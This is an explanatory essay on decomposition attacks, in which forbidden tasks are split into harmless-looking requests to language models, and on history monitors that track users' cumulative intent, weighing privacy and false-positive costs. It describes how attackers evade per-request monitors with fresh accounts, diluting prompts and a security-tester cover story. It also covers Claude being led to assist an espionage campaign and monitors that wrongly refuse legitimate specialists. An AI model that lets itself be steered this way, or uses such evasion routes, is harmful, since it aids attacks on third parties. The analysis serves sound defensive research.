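# Privacy and false-positive costs of tracking users' cumulative intent

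## Harmful tasks split into harmless requests, and monitors that keep a history

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, train those models to refuse help with serious crimes, and many add separate software to detect misuse. Most of these safeguards check one request at a time, so a person can ask for forbidden help in pieces that each look harmless, then put the answers together. To catch this, a provider has to infer the user's cumulative intent, meaning the purpose behind many requests taken together. That requires records of what people asked, and the provider will sometimes suspect someone who was doing nothing wrong.

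A *decomposition attack* splits a task that a model would refuse into requests that each seem permissible, then combines the answers. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless analogy. Someone building a robot asks one question about battery chemistry, another about motor torque and a third about sensor calibration. The questions cover different topics, and a reader who saw only the one about torque could not tell whether it was for a robot or a garage door, but the answers all serve one project. A forbidden project can be split up in the same way.

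In a decomposition attack, every individual answer may be fine, whereas in a jailbreak the user coaxes a model into an answer it should have refused. Liao and colleagues had a model break each of 600 harmful aims into five neutral-sounding questions, then put the questions to eight other models, which answered about 90% of them without even a partial refusal. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how useful such answers are when combined. On fifty dangerous multiple-choice questions in biology, GPT-5, an OpenAI model since superseded, gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, mostly because it refused. A weak model that put sub-questions to GPT-5 and combined the replies scored 50.6%, though it would have got some of the questions right by guessing.

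These are laboratory results. Brown and colleagues call such attacks common and point to the misuse reports that AI companies publish, but a handful of reported cases can't show how often the attacks happen. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, concede that public collections of chatbot traffic can't show how often people pool answers like this. Nobody has published a figure for how many users do it.

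### Why closer reading of each request is not enough

A *stateless monitor* is a safeguard that judges each request alone. Even one that interprets requests very well can still fail when an attack is split into harmless pieces. Suppose one piece is a question about how a certain kind of network scan works, and a systems administrator sends the same question, word for word. The monitor sees only the text, so it must treat the two alike. If it blocks that wording 30% of the time, it blocks 30% of the attackers who send it and 30% of the administrators.

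The administrator's question is a *matched benign request*, meaning a legitimate request for the same help that an attacker needs. Sun and colleagues built 91 test tasks that models refuse, found that completing them took 365 distinct pieces of functionality, and assembled 11,393 matched benign requests for those pieces. They argue that better classification of the current request cannot remove the ambiguity, because the two senders differ in what they do with the answer.

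The argument is conclusive only for fragments that legitimate users also request. Sun and colleagues chose tasks made up of such fragments and excluded those that a stateless monitor could have caught. Real attackers may be less careful, and a fragment's wording can hint at its purpose. When Brown and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of the same attack it would be tested on, it got better at detecting the fragments, though it remained worse at this than at detecting jailbreaks. Stateless monitors can therefore be improved somewhat, and how much depends on how closely the attacker's questions resemble those of other users.

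A *history monitor*, called a stateful defence in the technical literature, judges each request together with earlier ones. The version in the 2025 benchmark stores each user's most suspicious prompts, up to thirty, as scored by a first classifier. Each time the user sends a new prompt, a language model reads the whole collection and labels the user, rather than the individual request, as harmful or benign.

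Such a monitor has no complete list of forbidden purposes to check against. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the set of harmful intents as unknowable in advance. Waiting until the purpose is clear is also risky. The same paper notes that an AI agent (a model that carries out actions with software tools) will typically have done some harm, such as accessing someone's credentials, several requests before the one that completes the attack. A provider that wants to prevent damage therefore has to flag people based on incomplete evidence.

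### Two cases from 2025

On 1 January 2025 a Tesla Cybertruck blew up outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Its driver, a US Army Green Beret named Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just before, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The Associated Press article *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025) reports that he asked about subjects including explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Sport shooters and people planning a party ask about these things too. Brown and colleagues open their benchmark paper with the case as an example of a task split into queries that look harmless on their own.

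Livelsberger's case is an imperfect example of a harmful task split into harmless requests. ABC News (2025) quoted an assistant sheriff who said that Livelsberger had also tried to work out the amount of explosives needed for the blast he wanted. A stateless monitor might have caught that question, depending on its wording, but police had not released the full prompts when these reports appeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*, he sent at least 17 prompts within about an hour. A monitor that kept an hour of history would have had access to all of them, and nothing in the reporting suggests that months of history would have revealed more.

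It is also unclear how much the answers helped him. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. Tom's Hardware took the assistant sheriff to mean that an answer about firing speed was instrumental to the plan. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, which covers the same press conference, reports that officials were still unsure what set off the explosion and were considering the muzzle flash of the fatal shot as a possible cause. For the investigation afterwards, police had at least some of the questions from his own phone, according to The Gazette's *Green Beret who died in Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion used generative AI* (2025). The Las Vegas case is decent evidence that questions can look worse together than apart, but it gives little support for keeping everybody's questions for a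 long time.

The second case is bigger and fits the definition better. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking credentials, and passed them to Claude without revealing the wider plan. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

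Anthropic wrote that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. Judging requests one at a time had failed for a while, and the attack was detected through something visible only across many requests. Investigators also clearly had data about past activity, since they used Claude to help analyse what Anthropic called enormous amounts of it.

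Anthropic did not disclose which logs it kept or for how long, how it linked accounts to one another, or whether the first alarm came from the content of the requests or their volume, which peaked at several operations a second. The difference matters for privacy because a provider can count requests without storing what anyone wrote. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic found the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. That may be right, but Anthropic's full report does not describe it. Anthropic is also the only source for the incident, and it gave no count of legitimate security testers who came under suspicion. That count matters because a real tester could truthfully give the attackers' cover story, and Anthropic noted that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source testing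 tools.

### Five things a provider may do with a history

"Monitoring" covers several activities that a provider can do separately. They are easier to distinguish with a hypothetical case, in which a hospital toxicologist asks a chatbot about poisons, sometimes from her work account and sometimes from a private one.

- *Retention* is keeping her prompts and the answers after the model has replied. The provider might store each session in its own file for a month and never connect one file with another.
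- *Linkage* is connecting requests from different sessions or accounts to one person or group. The provider might notice the same payment card on both accounts and join them for billing, without drawing any conclusion about her.
- *Profiling* is deriving a score or conclusion about her from the joined record. Software might rate her as a moderate risk, below the level at which anyone looks.
- *Staff review* begins when an employee opens the record and reads it. The employee might see within minutes that she treats overdoses, and close the file.
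- *Acting on a flag* means that something happens to her: the provider refuses her requests, limits or suspends her account, or reports her to the police.

A *flag* is only the monitor's judgement that a request or user is suspect. It may lead to all, some or none of the consequences in the last item.

Human review doesn't always come before action on a flag, either. In the 2025 benchmark's design, a flag from the software leads directly to the denial of further requests, and no human reads anything. This keeps a stranger from reading the toxicologist's conversations, but it also removes the reviewer who would have cleared her. A promise about one activity, such as employees never reading chats, reveals little about the others. The provider may still keep the chats for years and score its users every day.

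### One conversation, one account, many accounts

How much a provider has to keep depends on how widely an attacker spreads the requests.

Within a single conversation, the monitor can read the earlier messages, which the model already needs to reply. The provider can delete everything when the conversation ends. If Livelsberger typed his questions into one chat, a monitor would have needed only the messages in that chat.

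The next span is one account over time. People constantly open new chats for innocent reasons, and a monitor that follows them across chats needs stored records and some way to link them. The 2025 benchmark assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's queries to a stable account. Even then, the monitor has to find the requests that belong together. Ordinary similarity search does this badly, since the robot builder's questions about batteries and torque share almost no words. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small model to retrieve past requests that might serve the same hidden aim, and passed them to a second model to judge. Their system looks for a shared purpose in every history it searches, even when the user's requests have none.

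The broadest monitors cover many accounts, because an attacker can register more than one. In the 2026 monitor from Brown and colleagues, software gives every request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form one campaign. In their simulations, about 99% of traffic passed with negligible extra delay. But the monitor still scores and groups every request, and how it treats one user's request depends partly on what strangers have asked.

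Sun and colleagues point out two ways that grouping requests can go wrong. The monitor can split one attacker's requests across several histories, which can let the attack go undetected, or it can merge the requests of unrelated people, whose innocent questions can together look like a plot. A shared account in a school laboratory would be enough to cause the second error. Sun and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the visible requests can fully make up for not knowing who receives the answers, which limits what a history can show about intent.

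Tracking users' requests over time harms them in two ways. Everyone whose requests a provider keeps, links or reads loses some privacy, though nearly all of them will never come under suspicion. Some legitimate users will also be flagged or blocked by mistake, which is called a *false positive*. False positives most affect people like toxicologists and systems administrators, whose ordinary work requires the same pieces of help that an attacker needs. A false positive can also lead to a further loss of privacy, since the obvious way for a wrongly flagged user to clear her name is to tell the provider who she is and where she works.

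## What a history of requests can show about intent

Whether a flag is a false positive depends on what the user meant to do, and a provider has no direct record of that, only requests, answers and some account information. A monitor might use these to infer what the requests would help someone do, whether one party holds all the answers, or what that party means to do with them. Technical papers often use "intent" for all three, which makes it hard to tell what a given monitor has detected.

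### Help, possession and purpose

The help that a request seeks is the easiest of these to establish, because it depends on the text rather than the person. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which announces a pilot programme to give defenders the company's most capable models, uses the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A user could send this request in order to fix the vulnerabilities or to exploit them. OpenAI acknowledges that, because of this ambiguity, restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered people working in good faith.

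*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, describes a way to answer ambiguous questions without guessing the user's intent. It discusses a question about pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, which could come from a hobbyist or from someone planning harm. The method trains a model to control what its answer contains, so the user may get a general explanation without the dangerous detail. This helps less with decomposition attacks than with single answers, because each answer in such an attack is already acceptable.

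*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* defines such attacks by whether the requests jointly accomplish a harmful intent. This tests whether the requests would together help someone cause harm, not whether the user means to, so requests from someone who needed the same help for a good reason would also meet the definition.

The detector in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) checks whether a user has accumulated the components of something harmful, and deliberately leaves what the user wants to a separate signal. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model reads the answers and marks which components they supplied. Software adds those components to the user's inventory, which never shrinks, and flags the user once the inventory holds a set fraction of the components required for any listed attack.

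Isak and Dressman prefer this inventory to judging intent because users can lie. Anyone can claim to be a student working on a class project, but a real student would make the same claim, and the inventory would treat both the same way. The design allows a provider to add evidence of intent as another layer, but the paper doesn't test whether such a layer would clear legitimate users. Its 336 test scenarios came from public ChatGPT conversations and attack attempts, and the paper describes no legitimate specialist who had gathered a full set of components.

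Other monitors try to judge purpose from how a conversation develops. *THRD* (2026) describes a component that infers "cumulative intent" from features such as role-play, a drift towards more sensitive topics, and earlier messages that form a chain leading to harm. The component then labels the conversation safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026) uses a finer scale. One level covers conversations on a sensitive topic that remain "credibly benign in purpose and scope", and the next covers conversations that are heading towards harm but whose latest request is still safe to answer.

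A separate level for sensitive but benign conversations is an improvement, since a toxicologist's conversations fit poorly into a system with only two labels. But whoever assigns the level still has only the text of the conversation to judge from. A shift from general questions to specific ones may be a sign that someone is working towards a forbidden answer, but people also ask questions in that order when they are learning a subject.

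### A vaccine researcher and an attacker

Suppose a vaccine researcher and an attacker each send the same ten questions about a virus, in the same order, from accounts of the same age. Each question is acceptable alone, but the ten answers together would help either of them. A monitor could correctly detect that the answers add up to dangerous knowledge and that each sender has all ten, since each used a single account. Because these findings would be the same for both people, the monitor would have no basis for flagging one and clearing the other.

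Ten strangers who each ask one of the questions are a different case, because nobody among them ends up with the whole set.

| Who sent the ten questions | Do the answers add up to dangerous help? | Does one party hold them all? | Does anyone intend harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One vaccine researcher | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ten strangers, one question each | Yes | No | No |

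A monitor with a record of who held the answers could clear the ten strangers. To clear the researcher, the provider would need evidence of her purpose, which in this example has to come from outside the requests, for instance from her employer.

Real pairs will seldom match so exactly. An attacker may ask something that a researcher has no reason to ask, and a researcher may paste in part of a grant application. The history then carries some information about purpose. How much depends on how often attackers produce such a history compared with legitimate users. If attackers produce it ten times as often, the odds that this user is an attacker rise tenfold. If both groups produce it equally often, the odds stay the same even if the history covers a year, because nothing in it distinguishes the two groups.

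### Two worlds with identical records

The August 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University is about who ends up with the answers. They distinguish requests that the provider can connect, such as those from one account, from requests whose answers reach one party, which they call an access coalition.

The central argument compares two hypothetical cases. A forbidden task needs three pieces of help, A, B and C, and three accounts ask for one piece each. In the first case, all three accounts belong to an attacker who combines the answers on her own computer. In the second, they belong to three strangers who never meet. The wording, timing, order and account details are identical in both cases. The only difference is whether someone combines the answers, which the provider can't observe.

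The same monitor runs in both worlds, with the same random numbers if it makes random choices. The first request is the same in each world, so the monitor makes the same decision about it. Its records therefore still match, and it makes the same decisions about the second and third requests too. Allowing all three lets an attack through in one world and properly serves three customers in the other. Refusing one prevents an attack in one world and turns away an innocent customer in the other. Refusing everyone prevents every attack but still doesn't reveal which world the monitor is in.

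More computation wouldn't help, because anything the provider calculates from the requests would come out the same in both worlds. Sun and colleagues extend the proof to all such calculations, including summaries, suspicion scores, draft answers and the model's internal activity. Filtering the draft answers could still change what help the user gets. To tell the worlds apart, the provider needs information from another source, such as a verified identity or a trustworthy record of what someone did with the answers.

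The proof establishes only that some records fit both worlds, not that such records are common or that both worlds are equally likely when they occur. If somebody opened the three accounts in the same minute and paid for them with the same card, the provider would have good reason to suspect one person. Sun and colleagues accept that accounts, timing and routing can reveal such connections, and they let the monitor use all three. Grouping similar requests across accounts can work when attackers leave traces that legitimate users don't. In simulations by Brown and colleagues, the 2026 monitor that groups requests this way caught a larger share of distributed attacks than a standard monitor did.

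The argument also doesn't cover the vaccine researcher, because Sun and colleagues assume that no legitimate party ever obtains every piece of a forbidden task. For comparison, they describe a reference monitor that can observe who holds the answers. It stops every attack without refusing any benign request, but only because of that assumption. It would refuse the vaccine researcher's last question, since the answer would give her every piece.

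### What protection costs legitimate users

The idea that protection against split-up tasks must burden legitimate users in some way predates the 2026 monitors. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) measured information leakage by how much more confident an attacker becomes in the right answer to a forbidden question after a series of harmless-looking exchanges. They defined a safe system as one that keeps the expected leak from each answer below a limit, ε.

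Under the simplest conditions that Glukhov and colleagues consider, *k* answers that each leak at most ε can together leak as much as *k* × ε, though the bound has a further term when the answers depend on one another. A limit that is strict enough for one answer may therefore be far too loose for a hundred. The provider has to make every answer less informative or find out how many answers each person has collected.

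The limit on what attackers can learn also restricts legitimate users. A legitimate user can learn at most ε from an answer, plus two allowances. The first covers whatever she wants to know that the forbidden knowledge would leave unsettled. The second covers information that makes an attacker more confident of a harmless conclusion. If the forbidden knowledge would fully settle the vaccine researcher's question, the first allowance is zero. Unless the second allowance applies, she can then learn no more than ε, the same small amount that the provider allows an attacker.

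Glukhov and colleagues concluded that proper defences will "inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users". Their theorem bounds what one user can learn and assumes that a user's benefit is the information she gains. It doesn't show how many people a provider would have to turn away. Sun and colleagues give that number for a simplified setting.

They imagine an ideal monitor with unlimited computing power, the whole visible history and every account link that the provider can establish. If it wants, it can also have perfect knowledge of what help each request provides. No real monitor that works from the same records can do better. The attacker fixes the plan in advance, sends one request for each piece of help and never tries again. If nothing visible separates the attacker's requests from matched benign requests, then the lowest attack success rate that the ideal monitor can achieve is:

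attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of matched benign requests that the monitor refuses during one attack campaign. D is the number it would have to refuse to be certain of stopping every forbidden task. A task fails if any necessary piece of help is missing, so the monitor only needs to refuse the piece that the fewest legitimate users ask for. Counting those users' requests for each task and adding the counts gives D. The "max" only prevents the result from falling below zero.

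A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose there is one forbidden task, and its least requested piece attracts five indistinguishable requests, four from legitimate users and one from the attacker. To refuse the attacker half the time, the monitor has to refuse each legitimate user half the time too, which makes two wrongful refusals on average. So B is 2, D is 4, and the attack succeeds half the time. To be certain of stopping the attack, the monitor has to refuse all five requests.

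With many tasks, the ideal monitor makes one random draw for the whole campaign. It refuses the chosen piece of every task to everybody with probability B/D, and otherwise refuses nothing. Sharing the draw matters if a single successful task counts as a defeat. With two tasks and a 50% chance of refusal, at least one task succeeds half the time under a shared draw, compared with three-quarters of the time under separate draws. This calculation gives the limit on what any monitor with the same information could achieve, although no company would run a service this way.

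The formula's most important assumption is that, given everything visible, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for the same piece. It also assumes that each piece gets only one attempt, that a task can't be completed any other way, that no request counts towards two tasks or two pieces, and that the monitor can identify which piece of each task it can refuse with the fewest false positives.

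Sun and colleagues first applied the formula to the 91 test tasks and 365 pieces of functionality, with one matched benign request for each piece. The least requested piece of every task then has one legitimate requester, so D is 91. To stop every attack, the monitor must refuse 91 of the 365 benign requests, or 24.93%. Sun and colleagues treat 1% as the highest acceptable refusal rate. At that rate, the monitor could refuse 3.65 benign requests on average, and the formula gives an attack success rate of about 96%.

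They then used their full set of 11,393 matched benign requests, with 10 to 53 for each piece. D rose to 1,998, and stopping every attack meant refusing 17.54% of the set. That share falls somewhat if tasks have pieces in common, since one refusal can then disrupt several tasks. It was 13.41% when 80% of the pieces were shared.

If the number of legitimate requests for every piece grows by the same factor, the percentage refused stays the same but the number of refusals grows. A monitor set to disrupt half of the tasks, starting with those that require the fewest benign refusals, refuses 5.76% of matched benign requests. That is 656 requests in the original set and 20,992 with 32 times as many legitimate requests, for the same protection against the same attack. A popular service would turn away far more innocent people than a small one, even if it faced no more attackers.

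These percentages cover only matched benign requests, which may be a tiny part of what people ask. In one of the paper's simulated mixes they made up 0.061% of benign traffic, so refusing a quarter of them would affect fewer than two in every 10,000 benign requests. A provider could consider that negligible, but a systems administrator whose job consists of such requests would have a quarter of them refused.

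All the figures come from constructed data, with no real administrators or attackers involved. Sun and colleagues began with 500 synthetic programming tasks in cybersecurity, which they ran only in a local sandbox, and kept those that met their conditions. Language models wrote the matched benign requests by moving each fragment into an innocent setting, and automated tests confirmed that each new request required the same functionality. The formula holds wherever its assumptions do, but the experiment can't show how often they hold in practice. If real administrators word their requests differently from attackers, an ideal monitor could do better than the formula suggests. The percentages also don't transfer to biology, where the number of legitimate users who need each piece of help could be quite different.

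### Why lasting accounts lower the cost

The formula assumes that an attacker's request looks the same as a legitimate one, but an account's history can help distinguish them. Suppose a company's security team asks for help with network scans every week from the same account, and an account opened this morning makes the same request. The monitor can help the team and refuse the new account.

Sun and colleagues calculated how much difference this could make by regrouping the same 11,393 matched benign requests and changing nothing else. The attacker still makes one attempt, always under a new identity.

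In the favourable version, all the benign requests for a given piece come from one stable, recognisable group. The monitor chooses one piece of each task, refuses the first request for it from each new group, and allows that group's later requests. Each stable group therefore loses one request. The 91 refusals, one per task, are about 0.80% of the matched benign requests, and every attack fails.

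In the unfavourable version, every benign workflow, meaning the requests that one ordinary user sends for one task, arrives under a fresh identity, so everyone who asks for one of the chosen pieces is a newcomer. To stop the attacks, the monitor has to refuse all 1,998 of those requests (17.54%). Legitimate users ask for the same things in both versions, but the monitor refuses them about 22 times as often when it can't recognise them.

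Neither version resembles a real service. The favourable one treats all the legitimate users of a particular kind of help as if they shared one familiar account. Sun and colleagues therefore also assigned the benign requests to groups at random, in hundreds of different ways, and let the monitor refuse 1% of them. About 80% of attacks succeeded in the median case, compared with 36% at the fifth percentile and 91% at the ninety-fifth. Partly recognisable accounts helped, but most attacks usually still succeeded at that level of refusals.

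Sun and colleagues also tested a monitor that had exact information about the help each request provided, and its results still depended on how it grouped requests. When it kept one running total for all users, it stopped every attack but refused about 22% of matched benign requests, because unrelated users' requests kept adding up to forbidden tasks. When it kept a separate total for each visible identity, it refused nobody, but attackers who used fresh identities always succeeded.

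Sun and colleagues also prove that the favourable result disappears once attackers can retry and use identities that the provider cannot link.

Even where the result holds, the monitor detects familiarity rather than intent. The rule works because the model assumes that every attacker is a newcomer. But an attacker who works at a hospital could use its long-standing account, and a student on the first day of a course has no track record.

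### Anonymity and false positives

Someone who opens a new account for each project, or uses a service without logging in, makes it harder for the provider to build a profile of her. She also gives up the track record that might have identified her to a monitor as a legitimate user, which can make a false positive more likely. If the toxicologist asks about a poison from a new private account, the rule that refuses newcomers blocks her as it would an attacker, while her colleagues get answers to the same question from the hospital's account.

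How much a legitimate anonymous user loses depends partly on how many other legitimate users are anonymous. If only a few are, a provider can refuse newcomers with few false positives overall, though almost all of them fall on those few users. If most are, a new identity is poor evidence of an attack, and the provider has to refuse many more people to keep the same protection or let more attacks through. When 1% of matched benign requests are refused, the favourable version of the test could stop every attack, whereas the formula for the unfavourable version gives an attack success rate of about 94%.

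Recognising an account also takes less data than reading its history. A rule that favours familiar accounts needs a list of identities that have appeared before, perhaps with the kinds of help each has asked for, and a way to classify the current request. It doesn't need the text of past prompts. The gap between 0.80% and 17.54% therefore supports some linking of requests to identities, but only weakly supports keeping what people wrote for a long time. Linking also reduces privacy, especially when the identifier is a payment card or phone number that leads to a named person.

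A lasting account would keep a monitor from confusing the vaccine researcher's requests with those of strangers, and she might gain some trust as a familiar user. But it would also give the provider a more complete record of one person collecting all ten answers, and the questions would not show why she wanted them.

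## False positives: how many innocent users a history monitor flags

A monitor that can't tell the vaccine researcher from an attacker will sometimes flag her, along with other people whose questions resemble an attack. How many people that is depends on how accurate the monitor is and on how many innocent users it watches. Working it out takes four quantities:

- The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent users whom the monitor flags.
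- *Recall* is the share of attackers whom it flags.
- The *base rate* is the share of all monitored users who are attackers.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged users who are attackers.

Researchers who test monitors usually report the first two, or something close to them. Precision matters more to the employee who decides what to do about a flag and to the person flagged. It can't be calculated from test results alone, because it also depends on the base rate, which is unknown for decomposition attacks.

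### Ten attackers among a million accounts

Suppose a hypothetical service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to attackers. Its monitor catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, so it flags 9 attackers and about 1,000 of the 999,990 innocent users. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to attackers, is 9 out of 1,009, or about 0.9%. An employee who reviewed every flag would open about 112 accounts for each attacker found.

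The monitor is right about 99.9% of innocent users, but that doesn't mean a flagged user is almost certainly guilty. Assuming it does is the base-rate fallacy, which security researchers have long known about. Sun and colleagues cite a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on how the fallacy affects software that detects network intrusions.

With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the general formula is:

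precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The hypothetical monitor flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of innocent users, so an attacker is 900 times as likely to be flagged. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a user is an attacker by the same factor. But those odds start at 1 to 99,999, so after a flag they are still only about 1 to 111.

Better recall would barely improve precision, which would rise to only about 1% even if the monitor caught all ten attackers. For half of its flags to be correct when it catches nine attackers, it could wrongly flag only nine of almost a million innocent users, a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%.

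A higher base rate makes a much bigger difference. In the table, the monitor's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, and only the population changes.

| Accounts monitored | Attackers among them | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | about 1,000 | about 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | about 47% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9 | about 10 | about 47% |

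The second and third rows have the same base rate, one attacker in a thousand accounts, and so the same precision. But the monitor in the second row flags a hundred times as many innocent people. A provider can reduce that number by choosing whom to monitor. If it had good reason to think that all ten attackers were among the 10,000 accounts with access to its most capable cybersecurity tools, it could monitor only those accounts and avoid flagging innocent users elsewhere.

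However, the false-positive rate would probably rise above 0.1%, because people with access to advanced cybersecurity tools are more likely than other users to do work that looks like an attack. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would flag about 500 innocent users to find the same 9 attackers, and precision would fall to 1.8%. That is half as many innocent users as in the first row, but they would all come from one profession. The provider would also miss any attacker outside the group.

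The harm from low precision depends on what happens to flagged users. A provider might accept a hundred false flags for every correct one if a flag only triggers a second automated check. But if a flag closes the account, the same monitor would shut out about a thousand customers to stop nine attackers.

### From flagged requests to flagged people

Some monitors judge requests or conversations rather than users, and a small error rate per request can become a large one per person. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.2% of innocent requests, and each error is independent of the others. An innocent user who makes 500 requests has a 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of never being flagged, so about 63% of such users get at least one flag. The share is 18% after 100 requests and 86% after 1,000.

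Real errors aren't independent, because the same person tends to ask similar things. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and holiday plans may send thousands of requests without coming near a threshold, while a systems administrator may come near it every day. If 2% of users do work that resembles an attack, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of their requests and nobody else's, the average over all requests is still 0.2%. But after 500 requests each, the monitor has flagged about 2% of users, instead of the 63% it would flag if errors were independent, and each of those users has about 50 flags.

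So a monitor would probably flag fewer than 63% of users, but the risk to a specialist is much higher than that figure. In this example, a specialist has a 65% chance of being flagged within the first ten requests.

A history monitor's errors also depend on one another by design. It may store a borderline request that it lets through and use it as evidence against the next one, whereas a stateless monitor judges each request separately. Brown and colleagues ran into this problem while developing their 2026 monitor, which groups requests from different accounts. When six people spent two months trying to defeat it, ambiguous examples turned out to be able to stay in its memory too long and cause many false positives. The final version removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious examples in a group. That should help with repeated material, but a specialist who keeps asking new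 borderline questions will keep adding to the evidence.

Even an error rate per user needs a time span. If the invented monitor judged each user independently every month, with a monthly false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 1.2% of innocent users over a year, or 12,000 in a million. Published results for history monitors use several of these units, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

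### Monitors that follow one conversation or one account

The simplest history monitor rereads a conversation as it grows. Chen and colleagues proposed one in 2025 along with DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests a monitor of this kind. After every message, a language model reads everything so far and rates from 1 to 10 how suspicious the tasks are together. The monitor flags the conversation once the score reaches a chosen threshold.

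The Oxford researchers who ran these tests turned 582 harmful and 583 benign task sequences from DecomposedHarm into conversations with an AI agent. Their cumulative monitor had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.960, which means it had a 96% chance of scoring a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing would score 0.5. When set to flag at most 10% of benign conversations, the monitor caught 95.6% of harmful ones. A version given only the agent's latest message caught 78.4% within the same limit, which is decent evidence that the earlier messages help.

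Both percentages are shares of conversations. The researchers chose the 10% limit on false positives, which would be very high for a public service. In the benchmark, where half of the conversations are harmful, about nine in ten flags would be correct. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct. The researchers avoided a common combined score because misuse is far more frequent in a benchmark than in ordinary use.

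Some flags came before the agent had committed to anything harmful, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. Most tests count such a flag as a success because the conversation does turn harmful later. But a legitimate user might take the same steps and then do something harmless.

A further test used conversations in which the agent immediately refused the harmful request. Monitors that were supposed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations with most of the models tested. The simulated users had asked for something harmful, so these flags aren't false positives in the sense used here. But they suggest that the monitors react partly to how alarming a conversation sounds, so a toxicologist's legitimate questions could be flagged too. The researchers call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that high AUCs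 don't make these monitors ready to control real traffic.

In the 2025 benchmark, a buffer holds up to thirty suspicious prompts from one user's account across many conversations. Brown and colleagues first tried a monitor that read only a user's latest requests, fewer than 100, but an attacker could push incriminating requests out of view by sending harmless ones.

Selecting prompts by suspicion makes the buffer harder to evade, but it also makes innocent specialists look more suspicious than their full history would. If a toxicologist has sent 400 prompts, the model receives the 30 most alarming ones and none of the other 370, which might include her lecture notes and a draft letter to a hospital ethics committee.

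Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.71 when judging prompts one at a time and 0.86 when judging simulated users. A smaller model that Brown and colleagues had trained on examples of the attack improved less, from 0.76 to 0.79.

The number of innocent users a monitor flags depends on its threshold, so it can't be determined from the AUC alone. As a rough illustration, suppose the scores of attackers and innocent users follow bell curves with the same spread. A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would then have to flag about 40% of innocent users to catch 90% of attackers. The real curves may have different shapes, but an AUC of 0.86 is still far from the accuracy of the invented monitor.

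The innocent users in this test were harder than most to tell from attackers. Brown and colleagues built these users' histories of 10 to 400 prompts from WMDP, a public set of questions on hazardous subjects that leading models almost always answer, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by recognizing a hazardous subject. However, the test didn't pair each attacker's question with a legitimate request for the same help. When simulated attackers mixed in more harmless prompts, false positives rose significantly for every classifier tested, presumably because a diluted attack looks more like an innocent history and the provider has to lower its threshold to catch it.

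### Monitors that compare strangers

An attacker with several accounts can defeat both kinds of monitor, so some monitors look for related requests across all users. The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues groups requests with similar meanings. A second language model reviews a request if its group contains enough suspicious material from other sessions, or if the request is suspicious on its own.

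Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks in traffic from coding agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, and a benign conversation as a false positive if it contained a refusal. They therefore measured recall per attack and false positives per conversation.

With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the history monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of campaigns and refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of benign conversations. A standard monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75.0% at a false-positive rate of 2.72%. With a hundred benign conversations for every harmful one, the history monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and the standard monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. At this ratio, catching 85.0% of campaigns meant refusing something in 4.30% of benign conversations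 with the history monitor and 9.01% with the standard monitor.

At equal recall, comparing different users' conversations roughly halved the number of innocent conversations interrupted, but the absolute number is still high. At a rate of 1.47%, about 400 of 27,200 benign conversations would include a wrongful refusal. Someone who opened 50 conversations would have about a 52% chance of at least one, if the errors were independent. The monitor's advantage also narrowed as the number of benign conversations grew, and real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

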